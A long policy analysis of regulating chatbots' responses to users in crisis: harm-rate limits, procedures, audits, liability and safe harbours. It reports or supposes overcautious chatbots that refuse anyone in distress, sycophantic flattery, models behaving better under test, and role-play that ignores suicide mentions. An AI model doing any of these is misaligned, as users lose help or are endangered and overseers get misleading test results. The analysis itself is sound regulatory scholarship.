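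Procedures that need staff are the most expensive. China's December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI required a person to take over the conversation when a user clearly brought up self-harm (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*). By OpenAI's figures, about 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week may show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each takeover lasted 20 minutes, a service of that size would need 450,000 hours of staff time a week, or more than 11,000 full-time workers. Singer and Sheehan also cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a takeover could make things worse, because a stranger would suddenly appear in a conversation the user thought was private.

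A numeric limit lets the operator pick the cheapest method that works. Suppose hiring reviewers would cost an operator $1 million and halve its rate of harmful responses, while retraining its model would cost $200,000 and cut the rate by 60%. A law that required reviewers would make the operator pay five times as much for a smaller reduction.

A law that fixes a procedure can also keep requiring it after it becomes outdated. The US crisis line switched to 988 in July 2022. If an earlier statute had dictated a message with the old ten-digit number, operators would have had to keep showing it until the legislature amended the law. New York avoided this problem by naming 988 only as an example.

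These arguments are strong against rules that dictate a particular message or technology, but weaker against a duty to have a protocol. Singer and Sheehan note that California gives companies leeway in how they reduce the risk of self-harm and relies on lawsuits to punish failure, while China prescribes more of the method. A numeric limit can also go out of date, because the law has to define the harm being counted.

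### Proving compliance

Proving compliance costs operators much more under a numeric limit than under a required procedure. An operator can prove that it has a protocol by producing the document, and that it follows the protocol with logs and test conversations. To prove that fewer than 5 in a million messages are harmful, it needs a random sample of about 600,000 messages with no harmful responses. A small company needs as large a sample as a big one, because the sample size depends on the limit.

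Suppose a reviewer costs $50 an hour and reads one message a minute, and a protocol costs $20,000 in legal and clinical advice. (Both prices are invented.)

| Task | Total cost | Cost per user with 10,000 users | Cost per user with 10 million users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing a protocol | $20,000 | $2 | $0.002 |
| Reading 600,000 messages | $500,000 | $50 | $0.05 |

Both costs are fixed, so they are harder on the small company. It could probably survive the first, but the second might be more than the company earns.

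Some services would handle too few messages to prove compliance, however much they spent on review. A companion app with 200 daily users who each send 30 messages a day handles 540,000 messages in a 90-day quarter. Even if reviewers read every one and found nothing harmful, the app would fall short of the 600,000 messages needed to prove compliance.

Counting only at-risk conversations helps if the limit is loose. If 0.05% of messages are at-risk, as OpenAI estimates, the small app would receive about 270 of them a quarter, nearly the 300 it needs to show a rate below 1%. But for a limit of one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000, which would take 28 years even if every message came from a separate conversation. ChatGPT probably has that many at-risk conversations in under four hours. People in distress may be more common on companion apps, but even if they were ten times as common, the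 small app would need almost three years.

A legislature could instead make the regulator prove that the operator had exceeded the limit. This protects small companies but leaves their users less protected. With 270 at-risk messages and a 1% limit, the regulator would need to find at least seven harmful responses to be 95% confident of a breach. If an app's true rate were 2%, twice the limit, the regulator would fail to prove a breach about 70% of the time.

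Another option is a standard set of hidden test prompts, which a company can run even if it has few users. This would be much cheaper, but scores on prepared tests don't reliably predict how a chatbot responds in actual use.

Lawmakers can also exempt small companies, as California did for the audits in Adam's Law. But those companies' products may be the ones that most need an audit.

If the regulator does the measuring, taxpayers pay for it. California's justice department expected AB 1064, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025, to require one lawyer, one legal secretary and $100,000 for expert consultants, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). At $50 an hour, $100,000 would pay for reading 120,000 messages, a fifth of one company's sample.

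Users lose some privacy under either kind of rule. Reviewers have to read real conversations to check a harm rate, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that duties to detect a crisis make operators more likely to keep chat logs.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

An operator can avoid all these expenses by not offering the product. This is most tempting when nothing the operator does can guarantee compliance. Critics said that AB 1064 would put companies in this position because it barred companion chatbots for minors unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms.

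A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued that general-purpose models could not comply without excluding everyone under 18. Ordinary tips on healthy eating, for example, could encourage disordered eating in a teenager with an undisclosed eating disorder. The bill also covered chatbots that put validating a child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy, and the coalition gave the example of a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real. Under a rule about what a chatbot is capable of, a trivial failure like this can count as much as a serious one.

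The bill's supporters, including its sponsor Common Sense Media, said companies had caused the harms by choosing to simulate intimacy with children. They also pointed out that the bill's author had already narrowed it to the most urgent and harmful uses.

Newsom agreed with the critics that the bill might in effect ban the products for minors. He also argued in his veto message that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely, including how to recognise bias and misinformation, and that the state can't prepare them by keeping them away from it. He cited SB 243, which he had just signed, as an existing protection and promised to work on another bill in 2026. Adam's Law fits that promise because it does not bar operators from serving children.

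Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". The industry did lobby hard, and some of its figures were poor. In its veto request, CCIA (2025) warned that, in the worst case, California could lose between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue by the end of the decade. That estimate hardly applies to a bill on companion chatbots for minors, because it assumed that California would miss the main economic gains from AI after effectively banning most practical AI tools or restricting them to a tiny group of users.

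CCIA's more cautious estimate was about $44 million a year if companies moved 2,000 jobs out of California. But moving staff to another state would probably not exempt a company from a law about what it offers to children in California. An estimate of what one operator would spend on compliance would have been more useful, but the letter doesn't include one.

Because of the veto, nobody knows whether companies would have excluded minors. The answer may become clearer after Connecticut's law, which also depends on what a chatbot can do, takes effect in 2027.

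The same dispute continues over the GUARD Act, the federal bill to ban AI companions for minors, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved unanimously in April 2026. Aden Hizkias of the Chamber of Progress told Congress that the bill's definition of a chatbot could keep young people from low-risk tools such as AI tutors and language-learning bots. Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall, told Tulfo and Liu that companies should have to show their products are safe before release, even if that means some time off the market. Hizkias and Bernstein disagree mainly about whether it is worse to keep a useful product from children or to give them a dangerous one. Even if they knew a product's harm rate, they would still have to decide how much danger to accept.

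### What companies actually withdrew

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and then lower the limit. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company was responding at least partly to regulators' inquiries. The Federal Trade Commission was examining how seven companies' chatbots affected children, and several families had sued Character.AI.

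No statute required the change. SB 243, signed about two weeks earlier, allows operators to serve minors, and AB 1064 had already failed. Lawsuits, inquiries and bad publicity probably led to the decision, and the prospect of stricter laws may have contributed.

Some supporters of the ban worried about how the company carried it out. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that some teenagers might feel as if their best friend had just died. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids in Wake of Chatbot Ban*, she says suicidal behaviour has sometimes been associated with such an abrupt loss. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media wanted a more gradual withdrawal and more help for distressed teenagers in reaching clinicians. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but noted that it left in place the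 design features that make users of any age dependent.

The Chinese withdrawals have a clearer link to regulation. China's rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026. Tencent had removed the persona feature from its Yuanbao assistant in June, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. ByteDance's Doubao, which has more than 300 million monthly users, then announced it would switch off its custom agents on 15 July. Alibaba's Qwen disabled human-like and user-created agents on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) gives the same dates for Doubao and Qwen and adds that people had used these agents as tutors and assistants as well as companions.

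Doubao's notice gave only "product function adjustments" as the reason. But *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reports that both companies cited uncertainty about the new rules, because regulators had not yet published specific compliance standards. *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (Trivium China, 2026) also says that Alibaba took Qwen's features offline until it could work out how to comply. Together with the dates, these reports are good evidence that the rules prompted the withdrawals.

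This does not show that the rules banned AI companions for adults. ByteDance directed users to Maoxiang, a separate app where they can still create characters. Analysts told Lv that other companies may also move risky features into standalone apps that can more easily meet the requirements. Basic chat, including emotional support, remained available on the main apps, according to Global Times' *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions*. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, doubted that the rules would substantially derail companion services.

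Some users still lost something they valued. Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She told the Associated Press that the replacement app was not the same (ABC News, *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*, 2026). A 16-year-old in Henan had talked to Doubao about problems he didn't know whom else to tell, and he stopped using it after the agents disappeared. A ninth-grader told reporters that she could still use adult mode on another app, where she sometimes sent over 1,000 messages in one session. So the change affected adults, whom the rules on minors were not meant to protect, and did not reach every child.

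Neither case involved a numeric limit on harmful responses to people in crisis, so neither shows whether such a limit would drive products off the market. The Chinese case suggests that unclear procedures can do so, at least temporarily. A clear number might have reassured companies that were confident of meeting it. Products that companies never launched are even harder to assess, because companies usually don't announce a decision not to launch.

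### What users stand to lose

The best-known evidence that companion chatbots prevent suicides comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,006 adult students who had used the companion app Replika for more than a month. Thirty of them, about 3%, wrote without being asked that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

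Those answers deserve to be taken seriously, but they can't show how many attempts Replika prevented. The researchers recruited people by email from a list of the app's users, and those who liked it may have been more likely to reply. People who gave up on it within a month were not eligible, and anyone who had died could not answer. The study had no comparison group to show what the 30 would have done without Replika. Maples and colleagues warn of selection bias, and 37% of their respondents reported no positive outcome.

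Replika has also changed since the survey in late 2021. At that time, it supplemented its language model with scripts by clinical psychologists and immediately referred users to crisis services if they typed words associated with suicide. Replika did badly in the Singapore tests of 2026, so the survey is weak evidence about the current app. Miers and Yeh cite the survey in their case against heavy regulation, but the 30 students were using an app that already made crisis referrals. Requiring such referrals would therefore not necessarily eliminate the benefit.

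Surveys of young people are more representative. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in early 2025, drawn from panels recruited by random sampling. About 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 93% of those found it somewhat or very helpful. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) put the share at 19%, or about 8 million people, by November 2025. Of these, 92% found the advice helpful, but only 25% chose "very helpful".

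A user's rating of advice is weak evidence that the advice was good. The researchers point out that young people may have liked the answers because chatbots flatter and agree with them. Feeling sad or nervous is also different from being suicidal, so the surveys show more about everyday support than about crises. Still, in the later survey, 63% of those who had sought advice had told nobody they had done so, so if their chatbot stopped helping, the people around them might not know.

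Controlled trials avoid some of these problems. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* cites a meta-analysis of 15 randomised trials in which chatbots reduced depressive symptoms and distress by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. If symptoms are normally distributed, the average chatbot user fared better than about 73% to 76% of the comparison group. The effect is substantial, but according to the same paper, questions remain about the quality of the evidence.

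Many people use general assistants rather than chatbots built for therapy, and results for one may not apply to the other. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial comparing the two, which randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. With about 62 people in each group, the trial can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and is far too small to measure any effect on suicide. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, August 2026) still describes the clinical usefulness and safety of general-purpose models as uncertain.

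If chatbots do help people in distress, a numeric limit puts that help at greater risk than a referral duty does, because a harm rate doesn't measure how often a chatbot helps. Suppose one chatbot responds harmfully in 20 of 10,000 at-risk conversations and helps in 2,000, while another refuses to talk to anyone in distress. Only the second would comply with a limit of 10 in 10,000. Adding a limit on over-refusal would reduce this problem. A referral duty lets the chatbot keep talking, although some users may find the referral off-putting.

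Liability can make operators overcautious under either kind of rule. Miers and Yeh add that it discourages companies from investing in better ways to detect and respond to suicidal users, since any such work creates legal risk. That may be true of some companies, but others, including OpenAI, have improved their crisis responses while facing lawsuits. People with no other source of help have the most to lose from excessive caution. McBain and colleagues note in the earlier survey that 40% of US adolescents with a major depressive episode in the past year had received no mental health care.

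### Free-speech objections

In the United States, either kind of rule may also face a First Amendment challenge. EFF objected that SB 243 regulates speech by its content, and that objection would apply to a harm-rate limit too. CCIA opposed AB 1064 on the basis of minors' right to receive information. It cited a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and argued that keeping teenagers from a wide range of AI speech was similarly impermissible.

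The comparison is imperfect because people write the content of video games, but no person chooses a chatbot's exact words. Courts have not settled whether those words are protected speech. In May 2025, the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI declined to hold that they were at that early stage. A limit that counted only instructions and encouragement for self-harm would probably be easier to defend than AB 1064, because it would leave minors free to use the chatbot for everything else.

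Process duties raise a different problem, compelled speech, in which the state makes a company deliver a message. US courts are generally more willing to accept this when a business has to disclose plain facts about its own product, such as that the user is talking to an AI. SB 243 also makes operators warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, which is closer to an opinion and so easier to challenge.

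A crisis referral is factual, but it describes a service the chatbot's operator doesn't provide. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that California probably could not force pregnancy clinics to post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. An operator could cite that case to challenge a required hotline message. The state could answer that a suicide hotline is much less controversial than abortion, and that the state has a stronger reason to require the message when a user has just talked about suicide.

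## Combining numbers, procedures and liability

Lawmakers can combine numeric limits with required procedures, as US regulators have done for decades. The rules for drinking water, meat and aircraft show three ways to do it.

### Drinking water: a number unless measurement is infeasible

Under the U.S. Code's *National drinking water regulations*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets a numeric goal for each contaminant it regulates, low enough to avoid any known or anticipated harm to health, with a margin of safety. It then normally sets an enforceable maximum as close to that goal as feasible, taking cost into account. The agency must list technologies that can meet the maximum, but it can't require water systems to use any particular one.

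The EPA may require a treatment technique instead of a maximum level if it finds that measuring the contaminant is not economically or technologically feasible. It does this for the parasite Cryptosporidium and some other contaminants.

A chatbot law that followed this approach would make the regulator justify each required procedure by showing that it couldn't measure the harm. The regulator would struggle to show this for unsafe help with self-harm on ChatGPT, since OpenAI staff have already published rates for it in real use. It could easily do so for reliance that builds up over months, or for a small app with too few at-risk conversations to sample.

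The EPA may also set a different maximum if the technology needed to reach the feasible level would increase other health risks from the water. A chatbot regulator could likewise loosen a limit on harmful responses if operators could meet it only by refusing to talk to people in distress.

The comparison with drinking-water law is weakest where the law requires procedures instead of numeric limits. The EPA has to choose treatment techniques that it believes will prevent harm as far as feasible, and filtering water does remove parasites. No study has yet shown that a chatbot's crisis referrals reduce self-harm, so a legislature that required referrals instead of setting a limit would be relying on a much less certain remedy. Measurement is also harder for chatbots, because laboratories can agree on the amount of arsenic in a sample far more easily than clinicians can agree on what makes a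 good reply.

### Meat: plans backed by Salmonella tests

In 1996, the US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) required meat and poultry plants to write hazard-control plans and to meet limits on Salmonella. FSIS set each limit at the national prevalence it had found in surveys, which was 1% of samples for steers and heifers, 7.5% for ground beef and 20% for broiler chickens. According to the final rule, *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996), the limits did not represent a safe level of contamination, because nobody had the science to determine one. Plants could choose their own methods for meeting the limits, which FSIS expected to lower as the industry improved.

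FSIS did the Salmonella testing itself, at an estimated cost of $2 million a year. A plant slaughtering steers and heifers passed if no more than one of 82 samples was positive. FSIS chose these numbers so that a plant exactly at the limit would pass about 80% of the time. A plant that failed had to take corrective action, and after a second failure it had to reassess its hazard-control plan. After a third, FSIS would suspend inspection, and a plant can't legally sell uninspected meat. A plant exactly at the limit had less than a 1% chance of failing three times in a row (0.2^3 = 0.8%).

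This design protected plants from bad luck, but it was also lenient towards plants that exceeded the limit. A plant with 2% of its carcasses contaminated, twice the limit, would pass the 82-sample test about half the time and fail three in a row only about 12% of the time.

Supreme Beef Processors, a company that ground beef, was much further over the limit of 7.5%. FSIS found Salmonella in 47% of its samples in the first round and 20.8% in the second. The company sued when it was failing a third round and FSIS moved to suspend inspection. In *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (Higginbotham, 2001), a federal appeals court held that the limit exceeded the department's powers. The statute covered meat made harmful by insanitary conditions in the plant. FSIS tested the finished beef but not the meat coming in, so a plant could fail because of its suppliers.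 Supreme Beef blamed the trimmings it had bought.

The ruling was about what Congress had authorised, so it doesn't bar numeric limits in general. But chatbot operators could make a similar argument. The operator of a small companion app could blame the language model it licenses from another company. A legislature could answer this by stating that operators are responsible for the models they choose. An operator could also blame a high rate of harmful responses on having unusually many users in severe crisis. This complaint is fairer, since a service designed for suicidal people will have harder conversations than a homework assistant. The regulator would need to compare conversations of similar severity.

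The department kept testing after it lost. Food Engineering's *USDA to continue testing for Salmonella* reports that two failed sets of samples would now lead to an in-depth review of a plant's food-safety systems. In 2021 FSIS credited the 1996 rules with changes that included a 56% fall in Salmonella on broiler carcasses, according to National Law Review. That figure comes from the agency that wrote the rules. It also can't show whether the plans or the limits worked, because plants had to adopt both at the same time.

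Meat is also easier to test than a chatbot. Salmonella was common enough for 50 to 80 samples to be informative, and testers didn't face the problem that a language model might behave better when it is being tested.

### Aircraft: failure targets for systems, procedures for software

*AC 25.1309-1B*, the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on airliner systems, allows a failure to be more likely if its effects would be less severe.

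| Severity of the failure | Effect on people on board | Acceptable probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

The FAA treats a calculation that meets the numeric target as only part of the evidence, and it also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

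Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from the records of many similar valves. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, including software, so it lets manufacturers use development assurance, a planned series of steps for finding and correcting errors in the requirements, design and finished system. These steps must be more rigorous when the possible consequences are worse. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, quote the aviation software standard's warning that completing the steps does not give the software a failure rate. Rushby, in *Aircraft Software Certification*, puts the practical limit of random testing at about one failure in 10,000 uses, and testing for one in a billion would take 114,000 years.

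Chatbot limits could also vary with severity. A law might allow a missing referral in one of every 100 at-risk conversations, but instructions for self-harm in only one of every 10,000. The stricter limit is about the lowest failure rate that Rushby thinks random testing can confirm. A service the size of ChatGPT could supply enough at-risk conversations to check that limit within hours, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to show that a design is safe before it carries passengers. The main reason for not setting failure rates for aircraft software is therefore weaker for the largest chatbots.

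The rule against single failures applies well to chatbots. An operator that depends entirely on a classifier to catch suicidal messages has no protection when the classifier misses one. Ash's language model acted as a second safeguard, giving crisis resources in nearly all of the conversations that its classifier missed.

Some of the objections that Daniels and Tudor raise against software failure rates also apply to chatbots. A test result is valid only for the version and kind of use tested, and chatbot operators change their models often. Running a million copies of a program for an hour each doesn't show that one copy will run safely for two hours. Similarly, a million short conversations are weak evidence of how a companion chatbot will respond to someone who has confided in it for six months. Engineers disagree about how far to take these objections, and the international safety standard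 IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software.

Aviation's safety procedures are harder to apply to chatbots than its numeric limits. Aircraft engineers write down what the software must do and check the code against it, but nobody can check a language model's billions of parameters like that. The FAA also lets manufacturers assume that pilots will respond correctly to a clear warning if the task isn't too demanding. The equivalent assumption for chatbots is that a suicidal user who sees a hotline number will call it, but evidence from other settings suggests that most people won't.

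### Four designs for chatbots

Lawmakers could combine numeric limits and safety procedures for chatbots in at least four ways. One is a safe harbour, which protects a company from some legal claims or penalties if it meets stated conditions.

| Design | Inputs | Trigger | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investigation threshold | A random sample of at-risk conversations, judged under a fixed definition | More harmful responses than a set number | A larger sample, then an inspection of the protocol and records |
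| Release test | A hidden test of the product as users would see it | A score below the pass mark | No release until the product passes |
| Protocol with published rates | The operator's protocol, its harm rate and its classifier's errors | A fixed date each year, or a major new model | Publication, with penalties for missing or false figures |
| Safe harbour | An independent test and continuing samples from production traffic | Meeting the standard | Protection from some claims or penalties |

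Of the four, only a release test can stop a dangerous product before anyone uses it. But test scores poorly predict behaviour in production, so a strict pass mark could block a release for no good reason, as it might have done with GPT-5.6 Sol.

A low pass mark is easier to defend because it would exclude terrible products without ranking the good ones. In the Singapore study, companion apps did so much worse than general models on crisis referrals that even a pass mark of 50% would have separated the two groups. The law would also need an exception for urgent fixes. If an operator discovers that its chatbot is encouraging self-harm, the corrected version shouldn't have to wait weeks for a test while the faulty one keeps running.

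If operators must publish their error rates, lawmakers don't have to choose a maximum. In *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, written for the research institute Data & Society, Oduro (2026) proposes that operators report how often they detect a crisis, how many detections are false, how many cases they miss and how long they take to hand a user over to human support. California will publish a count of referrals, but these figures would make it much easier to tell a careful operator from one that sends everyone a hotline number.

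Published rates would need margins of error. A company that checked all 270 of its app's at-risk messages in a quarter and found no harmful responses could conclude only that the app's underlying rate was probably below about 1.1%. Without a common method for finding failures, the company that looked hardest for them would publish the worst figures.

### A trigger worked through

Suppose a state wants to investigate companion apps that respond harmfully in more than 1% of at-risk conversations. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Each quarter, clinicians working for the regulator judge 300 randomly chosen at-risk conversations from each app. If they find five or more harmful ones, they judge another 1,200 from that app. If at least 19 of those are harmful, the regulator opens an investigation.

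One app's true rate is 0.5%, so the clinicians should expect one or two harmful conversations among the 300. This quarter they happen to find five, which triggers the second sample. They find seven among those 1,200, or about 0.6%, and the regulator closes the case. At a minute per conversation, the false alarm has added 20 hours of reading. A fine triggered directly by five harmful conversations would have penalized the operator for chance variation in the first sample.

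Another app's true rate is 3%. The clinicians find eight harmful conversations in the first sample and 35 in the second. The regulator asks for the operator's protocol, its classifier's settings and a list of recent changes to the model. It learns that an update three weeks earlier made the app's characters stay in their roles even when a user mentioned suicide. The operator gets 30 days to fix this, after which the clinicians draw a new sample. It pays a penalty only if it misses the deadline or its rate is still too high.

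The two stages keep most acceptable apps out of trouble without letting many bad ones escape for long.

| True harm rate | Chance of triggering the second sample | Chance of an investigation that quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 2% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 18% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 72% | 63% |
| 3% | 95% | 95% |

An app with a 2% rate of harmful responses would have about a 98% chance of facing an investigation within a year. The first threshold is about as lenient as the one FSIS used, since an app exactly at the limit stays below the threshold 82% of the time. The second sample further reduces the chance that such an app is investigated.

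These chances hold only if the clinicians make no mistakes. If they wrongly marked just 1% of good conversations as harmful, the app with a true rate of 0.5% would appear to have a rate of about 1.5%. It would then trigger the second sample almost half the time and face an investigation in about one in five quarters. Fixing this would take little extra work, because a second clinician would check only the few conversations that the first marked as harmful.

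An operator can also cause a false alarm by improving its classifier, which then finds difficult cases it used to miss. An investigator can discover this by comparing the old and new classifiers on the same conversations, but an automatic fine would punish the operator for the improvement.

The design works badly for very small services. An app with 270 at-risk conversations a quarter would need more than a year to supply the second sample, so the regulator would have to rely on test accounts or go straight to the records.

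### Proposals for independent evaluation

Several of these designs need someone outside the company to run tests or judge conversations. Stanford HAI's *Request for Public Comment* (2025), a submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends designating a trusted evaluator for mental-health chatbots. Its six signatories, who include psychologists, computer scientists and a psychiatrist, knew of no public or nonprofit institution doing this work at the time. They suggest modeling the evaluation on the face recognition tests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Companies submit their systems, and the agency measures properties such as accuracy and demographic bias.

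Face recognition is easier to benchmark because two photographs either show the same person or don't. The signatories want clinicians and people who have experienced mental illness to help develop chatbot benchmarks based on realistic conversations with many exchanges. They also acknowledge that existing benchmarks fall far short of this. None can certify a chatbot as a therapist, and simulated patients may not react like real ones. A benchmark also measures only the model's behaviour, so it can't establish whether patients get better.

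Stanford HAI also asks that researchers get automated access to the public version of a chatbot. Researchers usually test through the developer interface, which can differ from the public product in its instructions, memory and personas. Cantor and colleagues got far more direct answers to dangerous questions through that interface than on public websites, so an evaluator with access only to the developer version could greatly overstate the danger to website users.

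Stanford's one-page brief *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* repeats most of these requests and adds that chatbots should effectively transfer users in crisis to appropriate resources. All four of its authors also signed the FDA submission, so the brief is not independent support for the proposals. The brief draws partly on tens of thousands of tests of commercial chatbots and the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm.

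In *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can’t wait*, Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, also calls for continuing oversight, arguing that a single approval is not enough for products that keep changing. He wants developers to track performance and report serious incidents, and the FDA to review any chatbot that diagnoses or treats patients. Oduro proposes that operators send standardised reports to state attorneys general about events such as escalating self-harm or reinforced delusions.

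Incident reports could reveal a severe failure long before it affected a measured rate. But they would be incomplete, because an operator often won't know what happened to a user who stopped writing. None of these proposals includes a maximum harm rate.

### The case for and against audits

The best argument for independent audits is that companies' measurements can differ from those of outsiders. Higginbotham recounts that in the second round of testing, Supreme Beef reported 7.5% contamination, exactly the limit, in samples taken alongside the government's. The government found 20.8%. The court didn't settle which figure was right, but a regulator who had seen only the company's figure would have had no reason to act. An auditor can also examine what no outside test reveals, such as the instructions given to an AI judge and the conversations a classifier didn't flag.

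Trade groups objected to the cost of the audits in early drafts of SB 243, and lawmakers removed the audits. Another objection is that auditors have no agreed standard to apply. They can check whether an operator followed its protocol, but a favourable report might lead parents to think the chatbot had been shown to be safe. Auditors the operator selects and pays also have a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce that problem by assigning the auditors and charging operators a fee.

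Audits can go out of date quickly too. California's Adam's Law requires an audit only every two years, and a company may replace its model several times between audits. Oduro proposes that operators keep a continuous record of the risks they detect and how their systems respond. An auditor could then examine the whole period. The record would contain very sensitive information about users, so the law would have to limit who could see it and how long operators could keep it.

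As first proposed, California's Adam's Law and a companion bill would have had auditors send their reports to the attorney general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Woman says chatbot pushed her son to suicide*. The enacted version normally gives the attorney general only a summary, though even that is more than most states will have. Audits seem worth their cost for large operators if auditors also judge a random sample of conversations. An audit of policies alone would mostly duplicate what a regulator can learn by asking for the documents.

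### Liability as a price on injuries

Civil liability works without a maximum rate of harmful responses or a required procedure. An injured person sues, and a court decides whether the operator is responsible and how much it owes. An operator can lose a lawsuit even if it harms only one user in a million, but it pays nothing for a high rate of harm if nobody sues.

Companies can take this into account before anyone is hurt:

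expected cost = injuries × share that lead to a successful claim × average payment

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an operator expects its chatbot to cause ten serious injuries a year, 20% of them to lead to successful claims, and each claim to cost $5 million. Its expected liability is $10 million a year, so a safeguard that prevents half of the injuries is worth up to $5 million a year to the company. If the injuries were harder to prove and only 2% led to successful claims, the same safeguard would be worth only $500,000, though it would prevent just as many injuries. Liability therefore gives companies too little reason to prevent harms that are difficult to prove, which probably include gradual withdrawal from friends and family.

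What the family has to prove also depends on the legal theory. In a negligence case, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, a company can be responsible for a defective product even if it was careful, but it may argue that a chatbot is a service or a form of speech rather than a product. EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026) announced a proposal that would settle that question by declaring chatbots to be products, and would set liability standards for injuries. More than 70 organisations endorsed the approach, and a legislator introduced the bill in Vermont.

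A recent verdict suggests that juries will consider claims about a product's overall design. In March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles found Instagram and YouTube liable for designing their platforms to addict young users, the Los Angeles Times reports. Families might make a similar argument about companion chatbots that encourage reliance. But a jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, and the case wasn't about chatbots.

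### The pending cases

The main test of chatbot liability is the coordinated proceeding against OpenAI in California, which included 33 lawsuits by December 2026. Coordination brings related lawsuits before one judge but doesn't mean any of the claims are true. When OpenAI described the proceeding in February, it urged people to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out facts. The cases could eventually help establish what care an operator owes a user in crisis and what a family has to prove about the cause of a death.

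The Character.AI litigation will provide less guidance. Megan Garcia's case ended in a confidential settlement in January 2026, so other companies can't tell what the claim cost or whether she would have won. A settlement can compensate a family years before a trial and appeals would end, but other operators can't learn from it what they should do differently.

### Whether liability deters improvement

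Miers and Yeh argue that liability discourages safety improvements. It could do so in two ways. A company that measures its harm rate creates a record that it knew about the failures, and a plaintiff's lawyer can demand that record. A company that fixes its chatbot also gives the plaintiff a chance to argue that the earlier version was defective. A company worried about lawsuits might therefore measure and change as little as possible.

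California's rules of evidence partly address the second problem. A plaintiff generally can't use a later repair to prove negligence, but the state's supreme court has held that this rule doesn't apply to strict product liability, one of the claims in the Raine case. The rule also doesn't cover measurements a company made before the injury.

The main reply is that doing nothing is risky too. An operator that ignores suicidal messages will probably face more injuries and lawsuits, and a jury may be harsher on a company that chose not to look. Without liability, a company would have less financial reason to pay for safeguards that reduce use of its product. In the same February post that described the lawsuits, OpenAI announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact to notify if they might need support. The announcement shows that lawsuits don't stop all improvement, but not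 whether OpenAI would have done more or less without them.

### What a safe harbour could protect

A safe harbour could keep most of the incentive to prevent injuries while making it less risky for operators to measure them. The broadest version would give complete immunity to any operator that passed an independent test. At present this would be bad for users, because a product could pass the test and still fail in long conversations, leaving injured users with no claim. Operators would also have little reason to do better than the pass mark.

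A narrower version would presume that the operator took reasonable care, and a family could rebut that presumption with evidence that the operator knew of a specific danger and ignored it. Another version would protect only measurement. A regulator couldn't fine an operator merely because its own sample showed a high harm rate, but could if the operator failed to act on the result. Families could still use the figures in court. That would leave some of the deterrent that worries Miers and Yeh, but without it companies could keep the best evidence of a defect from the people the defect injured.

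Either version would have to specify when the protection ends. Daniels and Tudor would restart a reliability test whenever the software changed, unless someone could justify keeping the earlier data. Applying this rule strictly to chatbots could leave an operator unprotected every few weeks and discourage useful updates. A more workable rule might let protection continue through minor changes, require a new test for each new model, and suspend protection if samples from production traffic crossed the investigation threshold.
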